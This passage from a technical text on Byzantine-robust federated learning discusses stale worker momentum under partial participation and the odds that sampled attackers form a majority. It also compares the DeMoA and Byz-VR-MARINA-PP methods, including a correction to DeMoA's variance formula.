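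### Workers that miss rounds

Stored momentum becomes stale because phones are often offline and a server usually samples only some of the available devices in each round. If a worker takes part in one round in ten and uses $\beta = 0.9$, the gradients in its average are about 90 rounds old instead of 9. By the earlier rough estimate, at $\eta L = 0.01$ the error from old gradients rises from 9% to 90% of the gradient's length.

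Sampling can also put attackers in the majority. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server samples 10 at random. Attackers make up at least half of the sample in 2.5% of rounds and more than half in 0.39%. Over 1,000 rounds, attackers have a 98% chance of holding a majority at least once. The server must sample at least 41 workers to guarantee an honest majority.

With server momentum, the workers store nothing, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, so they have no averages that can become stale. Attackers can still form a majority in a round, and the server's momentum then carries the false aggregate into later rounds. At $\beta = 0.95$, that aggregate's weight takes more than 13 rounds to halve.

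Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, solve the majority problem by having the server keep a running average for every worker. In each round it applies the aggregation rule to all $n$ averages, including those of absent workers, so the fraction of false inputs never exceeds $\delta$. If each worker takes part with probability $p$, the averages in their method, DeMoA, follow

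$$m_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \beta m_{i,t-1} + \dfrac{1-\beta}{p}\,g_{i,t} & \text{if worker } i \text{ takes part,}\\[2mm] \beta m_{i,t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dividing by $p$ compensates for the missed rounds. At $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.99$, each gradient enters with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The gradient noise in a stored average has a variance of about $0.05\,\sigma^2$, roughly the same as at $\beta = 0.9$ with full participation. But the gradients are 99 rounds old on average instead of 9, so the step size has to be smaller, and the theorem for DeMoA caps it at a value proportional to $p$.

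Random participation also makes the honest averages differ. Even when every gradient equals 1 without noise, they vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.21 at these settings, because some workers took part more recently than others. Attackers can hide in this spread too.

A simpler design would leave the average of an absent worker unchanged. Otsuka and colleagues reject it on the grounds that it has a higher variance, but their formula omits a cross term. The correct variance added in one round, for a worker with true gradient $\nabla F_i$, is

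$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2(1-p)}{p}\,\|\nabla F_i - m_{i,t-1}\|^2,$$

whereas DeMoA has $\|\nabla F_i\|^2$ in place of the last factor. The simpler design therefore has the lower variance whenever the stored average is closer to the current gradient than zero is. In the example with constant gradients, its averages all settle at exactly 1.

With 20% attackers and 10% participation, DeMoA had the best accuracy of the methods tested with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It adds no communication. The workers would not need to store their averages, since they could upload plain gradients and let the server update its own copies. Storing these copies on the server would take about 4 terabytes for a million phones and a model with a million parameters, at 4 bytes per number.

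Malinovsky and colleagues proposed Byz-VR-MARINA-PP in 2023, a variant of Byz-VR-MARINA that limits the damage when most of the sampled workers are attackers, without storing a vector for every worker. In most rounds, workers send the difference between their gradients at the new and old models. When the loss is smooth, an honest worker's difference is at most $L\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|$ long, so the server can clip anything longer. With $L = 1$ and a step of length 0.01, the aggregate can change by only about 0.01 even if every sampled worker is an attacker.

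Otsuka and colleagues object that the method requires large batches or full gradients, which take a lot of computation in deep learning. The occasional rounds with full gradients are also more vulnerable to attack, because there is no short difference to clip. In those rounds the server must sample enough workers to guarantee an honest majority, which means at least 41 in the example with 20 attackers among 100 workers.
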